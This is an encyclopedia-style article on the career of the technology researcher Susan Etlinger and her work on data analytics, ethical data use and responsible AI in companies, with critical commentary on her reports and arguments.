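# Susan Etlinger: career and work on data, AI and trust

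## Career: from communications to Altimeter, CIGI, Microsoft and independent work

Susan Etlinger is an American technology researcher who writes and speaks about how companies use data and artificial intelligence, and what gives people reason to trust them to do so. She worked for about a decade at Altimeter, a small research and consulting firm in the San Francisco area, where she became an industry analyst, someone who studies a technology market, publishes reports on it, and advises the companies that buy and sell the technology. She then worked on AI at Microsoft. She has also been a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an independent Canadian think tank, since at least 2019. Trade magazines from mid-2026 list her as an independent researcher and adviser. She reached her widest audience with a 2014 TED talk on big data.

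Much of the public record of her career consists of short biographies for conferences, speakers' bureaus and company websites, most of them self-descriptions. They are consistent about where she worked but seldom include a start date. For several appointments, the start date can only be placed between the dates of two documents.

### Rhetoric and public relations

Etlinger took a bachelor's degree in rhetoric at the University of California at Berkeley; her biographies don't give the year. In The ConversAItion's *Episode 21*, a podcast interview from her last months at Altimeter, she said that rhetoric interested her as the study of how people argue and persuade. She also liked that it belonged to no single field, so she could follow it into philosophy, history or law. As a student she also translated Italian literary works, according to *Susan Etlinger*, her speaker's biography on eSpeakers.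 In *Restoring Human-Ness to an Increasingly Technological World*, the interviewer Bryan Kramer reports that she had expected to end up teaching poetry at a small college, perhaps in New England. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) with Susan Etlinger*, an interview with the speakers' bureau Speaking.com, she volunteered that she was neither a data scientist nor a programmer.

Few employers hire rhetoricians, and the San Francisco Bay Area had many technology companies, so she started out as a technical writer. She then moved into communications, doing public relations for technology firms. Her profile on the start-up site Vator, *Susan Etlinger*, lists her first at the Daniel J. Edelman group of companies, where she ran global programmes for clients including Samsung Semiconductor, Huawei Technologies, Charles Schwab and A.T. Kearney, and then at Horn Group. She opened the Vator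 account in August 2007 but could have edited the profile later, so it does not establish the year she changed jobs.

Etlinger rose to senior vice president at Horn Group, a communications agency for technology companies. Sabrina Horn founded the agency in Silicon Valley and sold it in 2015, according to Emerson College's *Sabrina Horn*. Etlinger had left long before the sale. Speaking.com's page *Susan Etlinger* credits her with starting the agency's social media strategy service and advising clients through crises and reorganisations. The page is a speakers' bureau's sales copy, but the social media work fits with what she did next.

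### Altimeter, and who pays an industry analyst

Charlene Li, a former analyst at Forrester Research, founded Altimeter in 2008 to study how new technology, at first mainly social media, was changing business. The firm hired Etlinger in the spring of 2010, probably in May. In Web Strategist's *More Growth at Altimeter Group*, dated 9 June 2010, an Altimeter partner mentioned her recent arrival and linked to a welcome notice with a May 2010 web address. By then the firm had grown from four people to more than fifteen in ten months. Adweek's *Tech PR Executive Susan Etlinger Joins Altimeter Group* reported that she would join as a consultant and work with Li on leadership and management and on programmes around Li's forthcoming book, *Open Leadership*.

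Etlinger joined Altimeter, which had made its name with research, as its first full-time consultant. In *How The Altimeter Group Soared To The Social Stratosphere* (2015), Giovanni Rodriguez, a consultant who had watched the firm since its launch, dates her hiring to when Li began to compete for consulting money. She later became an analyst, though Rodriguez does not give the year. It was July 2015 at the latest and probably a good deal earlier, since she recalled in the podcast interview that she had begun to think about ethical data use in 2013 or 2014, after some time studying social data, meaning what people post and do on social media.

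Industry analysts base their research on interviews, surveys and briefings, in which vendors present their products and plans. One of Etlinger's last Altimeter reports, *Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), drew on a survey of 628 professionals at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, China and Southeast Asia. Analysts advise both the companies that buy technology and those that sell it. According to her biography on the website of Prophet, the consultancy that came to own Altimeter, Etlinger helped Global 2000 companies (the largest listed companies in the world) work out how AI would affect their business, where they could use it and what the risks were. She also helped technology vendors refine their product road maps, the plans for what a product will do next. Advice to vendors can also cover commercial decisions. The services that another Altimeter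 analyst, Lora Cecere, offered software companies included reviews of pricing and licensing, assessments of competitors and guidance on how to bring a product to market (Software Insider, *Personal Log Welcoming Alan Webber and Lora Cecere*, 2010).

Unlike many analyst firms, Altimeter gave its reports away, under a licence that let anyone share them with attribution. It called this practice open research. The firm earned its income from related strategy consulting, speeches, workshops and advice on retainer. The free reports drew attention that brought in clients, whose fees paid for more research. Altimeter paid the whole cost of the December 2020 report itself. Five years earlier, the firm said it had more than 150 client companies, including nine of the thirty in the Dow Jones index and sixteen of the Fortune 100.

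Some of those clients were also subjects of the research, a concern Li acknowledged in *A New Chapter*, her note on the sale of the firm. She answered that nobody could buy Altimeter's published research, because Altimeter made it free to all. Free publication prevents a client from paying to keep the findings to itself, but it does much less about an analyst's incentive to go easy on a potential client. There is no evidence that Etlinger did so, and her own claim to independence was suitably modest. She told The ConversAItion that, as she was not an employee of Google, Microsoft or Facebook, she did not have "skin in the game in quite the same way".

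Prophet (2015), a brand and marketing consultancy with more than 300 specialists, announced on 22 July 2015 that it had bought Altimeter. It planned for Altimeter's analysts to work closely with its clients and strategists while continuing to publish research. It did not disclose the price. Of the four people on Altimeter's original team, only Li was still an analyst there, according to VentureBeat's *Marketing firm Prophet acquires Altimeter Group*; the other two analysts were Etlinger and Brian Solis. Etlinger stayed for at least five more years, and the December 2020 report lists her as senior analyst.

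### The CIGI fellowship

Etlinger joined CIGI while she was still at Altimeter, before she went to Microsoft. In 2019 she wrote an essay for the think tank on the governance of social media platforms, and the author's note lists her as a senior fellow of CIGI and an industry analyst at Altimeter. Her biography for a conference talk on 7 September 2018, in O'Reilly's *Susan Etlinger* (2018), covers Altimeter and the TED talk but does not mention CIGI. She was therefore probably appointed between September 2018 and the end of 2019, though the earlier limit is less certain because a short conference biography can easily leave out a fellowship.

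Etlinger was surprised when CIGI approached her about a fellowship. In the interview with The ConversAItion, she recalled thinking, "I don't have a PhD and I'm not Canadian." She had come straight from business and had no background in academic research or public policy. As she understood it, CIGI wanted an industry perspective from somebody who had spent years watching how decisions inside technology companies affect people's daily lives. She described herself as something of a translator. She held the fellowship alongside her main job, first at Altimeter and then at Microsoft, and still had it in January 2025.

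### Microsoft

She had moved to Microsoft by 4 November 2021, when its "Director, AI and Innovation" gave a keynote at FWD50, a Canadian conference on digital government, on what AI ethicists do inside companies (FWD50's *The business of responsible AI*, 2021). The organisers' speaker page, FWD50's *Susan Etlinger*, identifies her as that director. She moved in the eleven months after the December 2020 report, almost certainly in 2021, because she was still at Altimeter when she discussed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's December 2020 exit from Google in the podcast interview.

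In her December 2020 report, Etlinger cited Microsoft and Salesforce as examples of global businesses that had begun to treat the responsible use of technology as a business necessity. Less than a year later, she shared the keynote stage, as a Microsoft director, with the principal architect of Salesforce's ethical AI practice. The overlap shows how small this professional circle was. It is not a sign that her earlier judgement was bought, since people do go to work for companies they think well of, but the report doesn't list Altimeter's clients, so readers can't use it to check whether either company was one.

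Etlinger has held at least two titles at Microsoft. She was listed as Director, AI and Innovation, in the conference listing of November 2021 and in an undated staff profile still online in July 2024. In that post she researched the future of AI, found and developed new categories of innovation, and worked on business strategy for the company's innovation and research efforts. *Introducing Leading the Shift, a new Microsoft Azure podcast* (JillArmourMicrosoft, 2025), a community manager's launch notice for a podcast Etlinger hosted, dated 31 January 2025, gives her title as Senior Director, Azure AI (Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing platform). If the staff profile was up to date in July 2024, she took the new title in the following half-year, but staff profiles often go stale, so the change could have come earlier.

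The second job was closer to marketing than the first. She led "thought leadership" programmes for Azure, meaning talks, articles and research that build a company's reputation for expertise. She was speaking for a company that sells AI, which may have influenced what she published under Microsoft's name. The latest dated record of her at the company is an episode of the Microsoft podcast, *The future of generative AI for scientific discovery*, released on 25 February 2025.

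### Present position

She appears to have left Microsoft between that episode and June 2026. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) ranked her ninth among technology influencers in its June issue, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) ranked her tenth among AI influencers the following month. Both list her as a technology researcher and strategic advisor with the affiliation "Independent / CIGI", and both describe her time at Microsoft as over. The two entries are so similar that they are better treated as one piece of evidence.

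The Org's *Susan Etlinger*, an entry on a website that compiles organisation charts, conflicts with the magazines. In February 2026 it still listed her as "currently" in the Azure post. But its headline title for her is "Senior Fellow, Global Policy", and it does not place her in any company's chart, so the record looks only half updated. Buzzsprout's *Susan Etlinger*, a podcast guest biography online that same month, matches the text Microsoft used in January 2025 almost word for word but omits the Microsoft job. The omission is weak evidence in support of the magazines.

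She appears to work independently and keep a tie to CIGI. The exact form of that tie is unknown because the magazines mention CIGI without listing a title for her there. The month she left Microsoft is also unknown.

### Speaking, boards and honours

Etlinger has spoken publicly throughout these jobs. She told Speaking.com, a speakers' bureau, that she took it up because anyone who produces research has to be able to present it, and that it terrified her at first. The bureau advertises a fee of $20,000 to $25,000 a talk, but its page still lists her at Altimeter, so the figure may be years old. One paragraph on the page says she works with "over 2,000 organizations", while a longer biography says "global 2000 organizations". Only the second version agrees with Prophet's biography of her. The bureau seems to have mistaken the name of a list of companies for a count of her clients, since Altimeter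 as a whole had little more than 150 clients in 2015.

During her Altimeter years she sat on the board of the Big Boulder Initiative, an industry group that promotes the successful and ethical use of social data. The board seat appears in her biography for the TED Radio Hour, in NPR's *How Do We Approach Big Data With A Critical Eye?*, but not in the conference biography of September 2018 or the Altimeter report of December 2020, which suggests that she had left the board by then. Her biographies of 2020 and 2021 also list her as a member of the US State Department's Speaker Program, which arranges for American experts to address audiences abroad, but give no details of where she went or what she spoke about. The biography Microsoft used in January 2025 omits the programme. In 2020 Lighthouse3, an AI research consultancy, named her one of its 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics.

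One engagement that stayed with her was on 9 November 2016, the morning after the US presidential election, when she was due to speak at a government agency on the strategic use of data. Two of the other speakers didn't turn up. People were surprised by the result and blamed bad data, so the event became an informal conversation about cognitive bias and the limits of data analysis.

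## Reading data critically and using it ethically

Etlinger had worked on bias and the limits of data for years before that morning in November 2016. She came to both subjects through the narrow commercial question of whether a company's social media work earns back its cost.

### From counting followers to measuring results

A company can count its followers, likes and mentions at almost no cost, and in the early 2010s many marketing departments reported these counts to managers as results. But the counts can rise for reasons that have little to do with business. Some people follow a brand for a discount code and never come back, and mentions increase whether customers are praising a product or reporting that it caught fire.

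Etlinger addressed this problem in two early Altimeter reports. In *A Framework for Social Analytics* (2011), she asked companies to choose a business goal before choosing a measure. Her six goals were a healthier brand, better marketing, more revenue, lower operating costs, a better customer experience, and new products or ideas. A support team, for example, might report how many phone calls its Twitter replies prevented instead of how many complaints it answered there. *The Social Media ROI Cookbook* (2012) covered only revenue (ROI is return on investment). She collected the methods companies were already using, from anecdotes and correlations to controlled tests and links that trace a purchase back to a post.

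All of these methods have limitations. Posts and sales both rise in December, so a correlation between them may only reflect Christmas shopping. A tracked link records customers who click and buy, but it misses those who read the post and then buy in a shop, and it counts purchases that people would have made anyway. A controlled test, in which some customers see a campaign and similar customers don't, comes closest to showing whether the campaign increased sales, but it is the hardest to run.

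Counting gets harder still when software has to work out what a post means. In CORDIS's *Tackling the ethical challenges of Big Data*, an interview on the European Commission's research website, Etlinger gave the example of the tweet "Oh great, I dropped my phone and broke it," which she said most language software would class as positive. She contrasted this with weather data, where the inputs and possible outcomes are more or less limited and prediction has become very good. She also thought people trust charts too much, since charts can look just as authoritative when the data behind them is terrible.

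### The TED talk

Etlinger generalized from these working problems in her 2014 TED talk, *What do we do with all this big data*. In *Learning From Susan Etlinger*, a 2016 interview with the analytics company InfoTrust, she credited the research firm Gartner with defining big data as data that comes in great volume, moves fast and takes many forms. Much of it is text, images, video and speech. She argued in the talk that people make these things and nobody can interpret them without knowing the context, so data has no meaning until somebody gives it one.

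Her main example was a project by the Health Media Collaboratory, a group of data scientists at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They were working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, to learn how people talk about giving up cigarettes. Before they could count posts about smoking, they had to work out what people meant by the word. On Twitter it had four main uses: smoking cigarettes, smoking marijuana, smoking ribs and "smoking hot" women.

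Suppose that 10,000 posts contain the word "smoking" in an ordinary week, and that 6,000 of them are about cigarettes. The next week includes a public holiday, and the total rises to 13,000 because of 3,000 extra posts about barbecue. A simple count would show a 30 per cent rise in talk of smoking, although the number of posts about cigarettes hasn't changed. Excluding the barbecue posts would correct that error, but the search would still miss everybody who wrote "cig" or some newer slang word, and people change their slang about as soon as analysts have worked it out. Electronic cigarettes went by so many names that the researchers needed a long, complicated query to find them.

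The researchers also studied whether a set of graphic CDC television advertisements, one of which featured a woman with a hole in her throat, had any effect. They found that 87 per cent of tweets about the advertisements expressed fear. They concluded only that the advertisements had jolted people into thinking, which might affect what they did later. Etlinger admired them for not claiming that the advertisements made people stop smoking. Some of the frightened people may never have smoked, and frightened smokers may not have quit. To learn whether anyone quit, researchers would have to follow smokers over time.

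Such restraint is difficult because the people who read data usually want something from it. An agency that has paid for a campaign would like to hear that it worked. Confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits one's beliefs, makes weak evidence look sufficient. So does the *post hoc ergo propter hoc* fallacy, which is assuming that one event caused another because it came first. If smoking falls after a campaign, the campaign may have caused the fall, but so may a new tax. Etlinger's remedy was her algebra teacher's rule, "show your math". Analysts should state their hypothesis, their method and how confident they are, so that others can see which steps they skipped. They should also ask whether the data showed the result or they accepted it just because it made them feel successful.

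Accurate numbers can mislead too. Etlinger described an assessment of her young son. Its scores were correct, but it gave so much weight to speech that it missed how he was teaching himself to communicate, by typing words into a search engine.

Etlinger concluded that because computers let people make bad decisions faster and with greater effect, people need more of the humanities, social sciences, rhetoric, philosophy and ethics, which supply context and train them to find flaws in arguments. She said that if she could spot a problem in an argument, it hardly mattered whether the argument was in words or numbers.

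That last step is too hasty, because although a careful reader with no mathematics could catch the barbecue error, many errors are invisible without statistics. If a company tests 100 useless advertisements and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, it should expect about five to look effective, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the wording of the results. Her suspicion of demographics has a similar weakness. She objected that demographic categories rest on assumptions about people's age, sex and address, when data on what people think and do is available. But an analyst needs those categories to notice that people who tweet are a poor sample of smokers.

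The talk reached an audience well beyond the analytics business. It had passed one million views by 2016, according to *Why You're Not Good at Social Until It Embarrasses You*, Convince & Convert's web page for a marketing podcast. NPR also gave the talk a segment in a *TED Radio Hour* episode on big data.

### The two reports of 2015

Etlinger devoted one sentence of the talk to privacy, calling for proper controls and for consumers to opt in. But privacy becomes more pressing as interpretation improves, because more accurate analysis reveals more about people. She told CORDIS that a photographic record of a city over time could show where people live and work, what they eat and whether they seem happier than before, and she asked whether those able to do this kind of analysis should do it.

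She took up both problems in January 2015 in an Altimeter report, *What Do We Do With All This Big Data*, which shares the talk's title. It covers how organisations extract insight from data and how they can use data in a way that earns and protects trust. That June, she and Jessica Groopman, a fellow Altimeter analyst, published a separate report on the second question, *The Trust Imperative* (Etlinger and Groopman, 2015). It sets out a framework for ethical data use, which means collecting, analysing and using data about people in ways they would find fair and could reasonably expect, beyond what the law requires.

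They wrote for chief executives, and their argument is commercial. The way a company uses data affects whether customers trust it, and that trust affects its reputation and revenue, so an executive who cares about revenue should look hard at what the company does with data. Altimeter's *The Trust Imperative* argues that long terms of service that nobody reads are no defence, because privacy is no longer a simple matter of public or private and depends on the setting in which people gave the information.

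The principles in the framework are borrowed. Etlinger told InfoTrust that they came from the Information Accountability Foundation. The Information Accountability Foundation (2018) describes itself as a non-profit think tank that works with regulators, policymakers and business leaders on data protection. Its paper *A Unified Ethical Frame for Big Data Analysis* contains five principles:

- Beneficial: the organisation can say who gains from the analysis and who bears the risk.
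- Progressive: the analysis achieves something that a less data-hungry method could not.
- Sustainable: the insight will hold up for as long as the organisation relies on it.
- Respectful: the use fits the context in which people gave the data.
- Fair: the use does not discriminate against people or harm them without justification.

Etlinger and Groopman added a list of questions for putting principles into practice at each stage of collecting and analysing data. Etlinger gave InfoTrust a sample, using the example of a company that wants to record what people keep in their refrigerators. She asked how the company would tell people, how they could opt out and still get a consistent service, what they would gain, and how the company might harm them by accident. She called the ideal "symmetry" between the people whose data it is and the organisation that uses it, by which she meant mutual benefit,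 fairness and respect.

In the same interview she discussed a well-known case in which a father learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant from baby coupons the retailer Target had sent her. Etlinger thought Target's aim was understandable, since new parents can become loyal customers for years, and asked who would have foreseen the outcome. This is too lenient, because many people keep a pregnancy from their families for a while, and a retailer that sets out to detect pregnancies could have thought of that. But the case does support her practical advice to work through what could happen before using the data.

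### The framework applied to a shop

A hypothetical supermarket has 100,000 customers with loyalty cards. Its analysts notice that people with diabetes are more likely to buy certain products, such as sugar-free sweets and particular foot creams. They write software that flags customers who probably have the disease, so the shop can send them offers.

The problem starts when the shop collects the data. Customers got the card for grocery discounts, and few expected that using it would reveal an illness. The shop could tell them plainly what it infers and let them opt out without losing their discounts.

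The lessons of the TED talk apply again at the analysis stage. Suppose that 10,000 of the customers have diabetes, and that the software correctly flags 8,000 of them but also wrongly flags 9,000 of the other 90,000. More than half of the 17,000 people on the shop's list then don't have diabetes, including some who buy the sweets for a relative.

Storing the list also exposes it to theft. Etlinger warned InfoTrust's readers that the more data a company holds, the more there is for thieves to take, and that it should weigh this risk before collecting anything without a clear business purpose. The theft of a list of grocery purchases is embarrassing, but if thieves took a list of people marked as ill, some of those people could lose their jobs, including people listed by mistake.

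The answers differ most when the data is used. A coupon for sugar-free food does a customer some good and little harm, as long as nobody else opens the envelope. Selling the same list to a life insurer harms the people on it and gives them nothing in return. The principle of progressiveness favors a simpler plan than either, which is to invite customers to sign up for diabetic offers. The shop would reach fewer people, but they would be the right ones, and it would not have to infer anything about them in secret.

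The framework leaves the company to both ask the questions and judge the answers. Etlinger wanted analysts, business managers and security staff to work together, partly because a manager needs a goal in view, while an analyst who knows too much about the goal may bias the analysis towards it. But all of them work for the company. She also told InfoTrust that a business should weigh the risk of using data against the risk of not using it, such as being overtaken by a competitor. A manager who weighs a lost sale against the exposure of a customer's illness in this way can justify many questionable uses of data.

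### Does ethical data use pay?

Etlinger and Groopman based their commercial argument on what they called "a gathering body of evidence". Surveys from the same year support that argument. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 8,000 consumers in the United States and five European countries in 2015, and reported that people will stop spending with a company, or cut their spending sharply, if they believe it has misused data about them or other consumers.

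This is evidence of what people say they would do. BCG also found that consumers tend to regard many uses of data as misuse. If they acted on both opinions, they would already have stopped buying from many ordinary companies, and they haven't. A convincing test would compare what customers actually bought after learning of a misuse with what similar customers bought who hadn't heard of it.

The link between trust and growth rests on weaker evidence. The MRS Delphi Group's *Great expectations*, a report from the British market research industry, cites figures from the brand-tracking service BrandZ that show brands with above-average trust growing by 170 per cent over ten years, while those with below-average trust shrank by 13 per cent. But people may trust a brand because it is successful, and a company with good products is likely to earn both trust and sales. Treating the figures as proof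 that trust produces growth would be the kind of mistake Etlinger warned about in her talk.

It is also unclear whether most customers are worried. In Morning Consult's *Navigating Consumer Trust in the Age of Data Privacy and AI*, a survey of 2,208 American adults, a majority thought that businesses use personal data responsibly and are open enough about it. Gartner's *Privacy Trends* (2025) describes growing distrust and advises companies to offer people discounts or payment for their data. Both can be true, since distrust can grow while most people still trust businesses. Gartner, BCG and Altimeter all sell advice to companies, so they benefit commercially from finding that customer trust is profitable.

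The larger gap in the argument concerns misuse that nobody sees. Customers in the BCG survey said they would punish a company if they *believed* it had misused data, but they first have to find out, and Altimeter's 2015 consumer research suggests that they often don't. Higginbotham's *Companies need to share how they use our data* (2015) reported Altimeter's finding that 87 per cent of consumers did not know what was meant by the "Internet of things", the industry's name for everyday devices connected to the internet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Altimeter Offers Up Privacy Lessons for IoT* quotes a different 40 per cent figure, the share with little understanding of how websites track them through cookies, the small files that identify a returning visitor. Altimeter warned of a "massive gulf" between what consumers know and what companies do.

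Suppose the supermarket would earn $2 million by selling its list to the insurer, but would lose $20 million in sales if customers found out. If it cared only about money, it would sell unless the chance of discovery was above 10 per cent. Altimeter found that customers were poorly informed, so the chance may well be lower. A shop may also lose customers by disclosing inferences they dislike, while a rival that makes the same inferences without disclosing them keeps its customers. A data broker, a firm that buys and sells personal information, has hardly any trust to lose, because most of the people in its files have never heard of it.

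Etlinger's definition of ethical data use doesn't depend on this calculation. She told InfoTrust that taking people's data without their knowledge, or using it in ways that could harm them, is not ethical, and she didn't mention sales there. An executive who accepts that will follow the framework even when it costs money, but one drawn by the revenue argument will need outside pressure, most obviously from the law, which can raise both the chance of discovery and the penalty. Etlinger did not expect much from the law. In *Innovation + Trust*, a set of slides for a conference of actuaries, Etlinger (2019) predicted that regulation would never keep up with technology. The slides also extended the commercial argument to AI, stating that ethics and innovation are "not a zero-sum game".

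## Bringing AI into companies: the Altimeter reports and the Microsoft work

Etlinger predicted that regulation would never keep up with technology. If she is right, companies will make many decisions about AI before any law covers them. She advised the executives who make those decisions, first in a series of Altimeter reports from about 2017 to 2020 and then in her writing and podcasting for Microsoft.

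### Choosing where to use AI

Her general introduction to AI was Altimeter's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by February 2018. It covers what AI can do for ordinary companies as well as for technology giants. Her main advice was to choose "narrow and clear" uses over "new and shiny" ones. A narrow use would be software that identifies customers who are about to buy something or switch to a competitor. The distinction is less firm than it sounds, because the report lists driverless cars both among the shiny examples that dominate the news and among the promising specialised uses.

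Machine learning software finds patterns in past records, so it has little to work with when a company's records are incomplete or scattered. Etlinger therefore wanted companies to look at their data early, when deciding where to build AI into their systems and where not to. But this is a technical test, and a supermarket with excellent records could pass it and still use them to guess which customers were ill. She addressed that kind of problem separately, advising companies to work through what could go wrong before they deploy a system, both to satisfy the law and to protect their customers.

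Etlinger also made predictions in *How is artificial intelligence transforming organizations?* (2018), a summary for a conference organiser's website. She expected a divide between organisations, including public institutions, that have data and those that don't. She thought repetitive work, physical labour and other easily automated tasks would be the most vulnerable. Her prediction about physical labour looks doubtful now, since the generative AI she later promoted at Microsoft produces text and computer code.

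A companion report, Altimeter's *The Customer Experience of AI*, examines how a company's relationship with its customers changes when software conducts part of it. Etlinger interviewed data scientists, engineers, designers, academics and customer experience specialists, and compiled a checklist from their answers. Her main recommendation was to treat AI, including the values it perpetuates, as part of the product. Customers hold a company responsible for an offensive chatbot even if its engineers didn't intend the offense. TTEC, a customer service company, introduced an interview with her by recalling Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that tweeted racial slurs in 2016 after users manipulated it.

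The report lists five principles: utility, empathy and respect, trust, fairness and safety, and accountability. They overlap with the principles Etlinger borrowed for her 2015 framework, but accountability is new and progressiveness has no obvious successor. Progressiveness required a company to ask whether a method that used less data would do the job, which could have led it to decide against AI altogether. Utility might cover some of this, but a useful system can still use far more personal data than its task requires.

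### Responsible AI as part of the routine

*Ethical AI*, a short guide from March 2019, is the closest Etlinger came to a manual for responsible AI, the industry's name for practices meant to make AI fair, safe, explainable and accountable. In it, Etlinger (2019) gave executives questions about their values, their engineering and management practices, and the uses they intend for AI. One question about uses is "Are there any we will not allow?" Another is about whose interests the company has assumed without consulting them.

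She told data scientists to look for variables so closely related that one can stand in for another, such as postcode and race. Suppose a lender deletes race from its records before training a model to predict who will repay a loan. In a segregated city, postcodes carry much of the same information. If the lender used to treat people from certain neighbourhoods unfairly, the model can reproduce that pattern without any record of race. Data scientists who find the link still have to decide what to do about it, because the lender may also have a legitimate use for postcodes, such as estimating local property prices.

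She proposed that product teams do an ethics check before starting work on a feature and another before calling it finished. Many software teams already keep lists of conditions for both points, so the check would fit into their routine. This is sensible, but a team that is late can tick the box without thinking. Etlinger warned against creating "the ethics police" and preferred to build relationships and raise awareness. But a company also needs someone who can stop a launch. The guide tells executives to ask who will make such decisions but does not suggest an answer.

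Etlinger admitted that there was no agreed way to measure whether an ethics programme works. She suggested, among other things, checking whether customers mention ethics as a reason to trust the brand. That would measure reputation, which a company can improve without reducing any harm. Elsewhere in the guide she asked a better question, which was whether a product affects some groups disproportionately.

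Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, sponsored the guide. According to its disclosure, the guide was a "custom research report" with independent findings. In 2015, Li had responded to concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing out that nobody could buy Altimeter's published research. By 2019, when Prophet owned Altimeter, a vendor could at least pay for a report. Etlinger quotes three people in the guide, two of them Salesforce employees. It ends with one of those employees predicting that organisations that work hard for trust "are going to win". Her December 2020 report presents Salesforce as an example of responsible technology use, and a reminder that the company had sponsored the earlier guide would have helped readers.

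The sponsorship does not seem to have softened the advice much. The guide recommends no Salesforce product. It tells companies that sell to other businesses to protect and reward sales staff who object that a potential customer would use the product harmfully. Following this advice would lose a software vendor some sales. In April 2018 Etlinger also moderated a panel on AI in large companies for another software vendor, Adobe, and then answered questions for its blog in *Creating our Digital World with Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

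Her slides for the actuaries' conference in 2019 explain why AI needed rules of its own. Under an older system, a bank might freeze any card used abroad if the customer hadn't mentioned the trip. A machine learning system instead estimates from the customer's history that a transaction has a 92 per cent chance of being valid, and authorises it. If that estimate is accurate, authorising 1,000 such transactions of $100 each lets through 80 bad ones worth $8,000, while refusing them all blocks 920 valid ones. Somebody at the bank therefore has to decide how much fraud to accept to avoid annoying customers. The bank also finds it harder to tell a customer why it refused a card, since the reason is no longer a single rule.

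Etlinger gave the actuaries one example of software that might reduce bias. When an Airbnb host turned down a guest, the site prompted the host to mark the dates as unavailable. A host who declined had to explain why. This made it more awkward to refuse a guest because of race and then accept somebody else for the same nights, though a host could still invent a reason.

By the end of 2020 she had also published a fuller report for large companies, *Innovation + Trust: The Foundation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

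### The survey of 2020

*Data and Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2020 report, looks ahead to 2021, but its figures describe companies in the first year of the pandemic, two years before ChatGPT. The figures come from a larger Altimeter survey on digital transformation. The 628 respondents were digital strategists and senior executives, with fixed quotas for banking, consumer products, healthcare, retail and technology. They answered multiple-choice questions about their own organisations or, if they worked for agencies or consultancies, about their clients.

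Of the organisations surveyed, 92 per cent used AI in some capacity. Etlinger nevertheless judged that AI maturity, meaning how far an organisation has moved from trying out AI to using it routinely with measurable results, was still at a fairly early stage, since most uses belonged to single departments. The 92 per cent consists of four groups, each with between 21 and 25 per cent of respondents: companies that were only testing AI in one department, such as accounting; companies that had used it in one department for years; companies where almost every department was using or testing it; and companies where every department used it to improve its work. So between 43 and 50 per cent reported AI in all or nearly all departments, which is more than her summary suggests, although many of them may only have been running tests.

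The answers varied with whom a company sells to. The companies furthest ahead were those that sell to consumers through other businesses.

| Type of company | AI is, or is becoming, critical to business strategy | AI in use across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to consumers through other businesses | 66% | 29% |
| Sells to businesses | 51% | 26% |
| Sells to governments | 50% | 22% |
| Sells directly to consumers | 42% | 11% |

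Etlinger explained a similar lead in data science by arguing that companies in the first row can follow the whole chain from consumer to business customer to themselves. She also found that the largest companies got the most continuing value from their data, presumably because they could afford the best data scientists. If companies in the first row also tend to be larger, size might explain much of their lead, but the report doesn't separate the two. She also wrote that banking and consumer products were the only industries in which "the majority" used widely available data strategically, but the report's figures are 40 and 36 per cent, both below half.

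Etlinger's account of why companies fail to scale AI is more convincing than some of the statistics. Of the companies surveyed, 58 per cent used digital assistants (chatbots and voice agents) for customer service, but only 56 per cent said they clearly understood what the technology could do. Etlinger accepted experiments because learning takes time, but she saw a problem when a company kept running trials and never expanded any of them. A small trial earns little money, so managers see no reason to pay for a bigger one. She thought a strong business case and an early success were usually enough to break the cycle. She also pointed out that customers don't know they are part of an experiment, so they judge the chatbot as a finished product.

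The pandemic showed another weakness. Citing *MIT Technology Review*, Etlinger described how changes in people's behaviour in one week at the end of February 2020 had disrupted machine learning models and supply chains. Models trained on data from ordinary years couldn't anticipate a sudden surge in demand for hand sanitiser. Yet 66 per cent of respondents said they were relying on data and "intelligent technologies" more than before. That greater reliance could still be reasonable, because managers in a crisis need fresh data even when their old forecasts have stopped working.

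Most respondents said their organisations had developed ethical principles and processes for AI and had begun to introduce them. Among companies that sell to consumers through other businesses, 37 per cent reported having responsible AI practices across the whole business, against 23 per cent of those that sell only to businesses. Southeast Asia led on AI governance, the rules and lines of accountability for an organisation's use of AI, with 35 per cent, followed by Europe with 20, North America with 19 and China with 13. If each region supplied a quarter of the sample, or about 157 people, the gap between Europe and North America is meaningless, but the gap between Southeast Asia and China is too large to be chance. Etlinger attributed that gap to government, technology adoption and culture, though it could also reflect how people in different countries answer surveys.

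All of these figures come from executives and strategists describing their own organisations or their clients. Having principles "across the business" might mean that engineers change their designs, or only that employees have been emailed a document. Etlinger seems to have seen the problem, because the report follows the survey with the case of Timnit Gebru, who said that Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. Google had people working on AI ethics, so it would have done well on a survey like this one. Etlinger concluded from the case that companies need to protect the people whose job is to find potential harms, as she also advised in the Salesforce guide.

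### At Microsoft

Less than a year later she was working for Microsoft. In September 2023 the company published a guide, *Building a Foundation for AI Success*. The guide and a related blog series organise the subject into five pillars: business strategy, technology strategy, AI strategy and experience, organisation and culture, and governance. They carry no byline, so the framework is best attributed to her employer. *The Customer Experience of AI* had listed what a company needs to get ready: culture and community, design, data and methodology, and governance. Both lists include culture and governance, but only Microsoft's includes technology strategy, which is also a sales topic for a company that sells cloud computing.

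Etlinger's name does appear on the Azure podcast *Leading the Shift* and its accompanying blog posts. In her launch post of 28 January 2025, she promised conversations with customers, partners and Microsoft experts about how they were using data and AI. Many of the guests had a stake in the products. Pixel Lab, a creative agency, had used Microsoft's AI tools to build a site where Coldplay fans could remix a film, and Ernst & Young had worked with Microsoft on the design of one of those tools.

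Etlinger mostly asked her guests questions. In the February 2025 episode, Ade Famoti of Microsoft Research described a model that proposes new inorganic materials, including a tantalum chromium oxide that a partner then made in a laboratory. Etlinger compared the present to the years from 1870 to 1920, when X-rays, aeroplanes and mass-produced steel arrived and nobody could foresee their effects. When Famoti put the number of possible materials at "10 to the 180", she stopped him to ask what he was counting. She also said that some decisions look beneficial in the short term but need correcting later, and that what people want from robots depends on where they live.

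She was good at getting a specialist to explain his work, but she did not ask how many of the model's suggestions had failed, or whether chemists could have found the same material by older methods. In her TED talk she had told people to ask for this kind of information. Famoti raised the main limitation himself, explaining that a drug candidate found with AI still has to go through laboratory and clinical trials.

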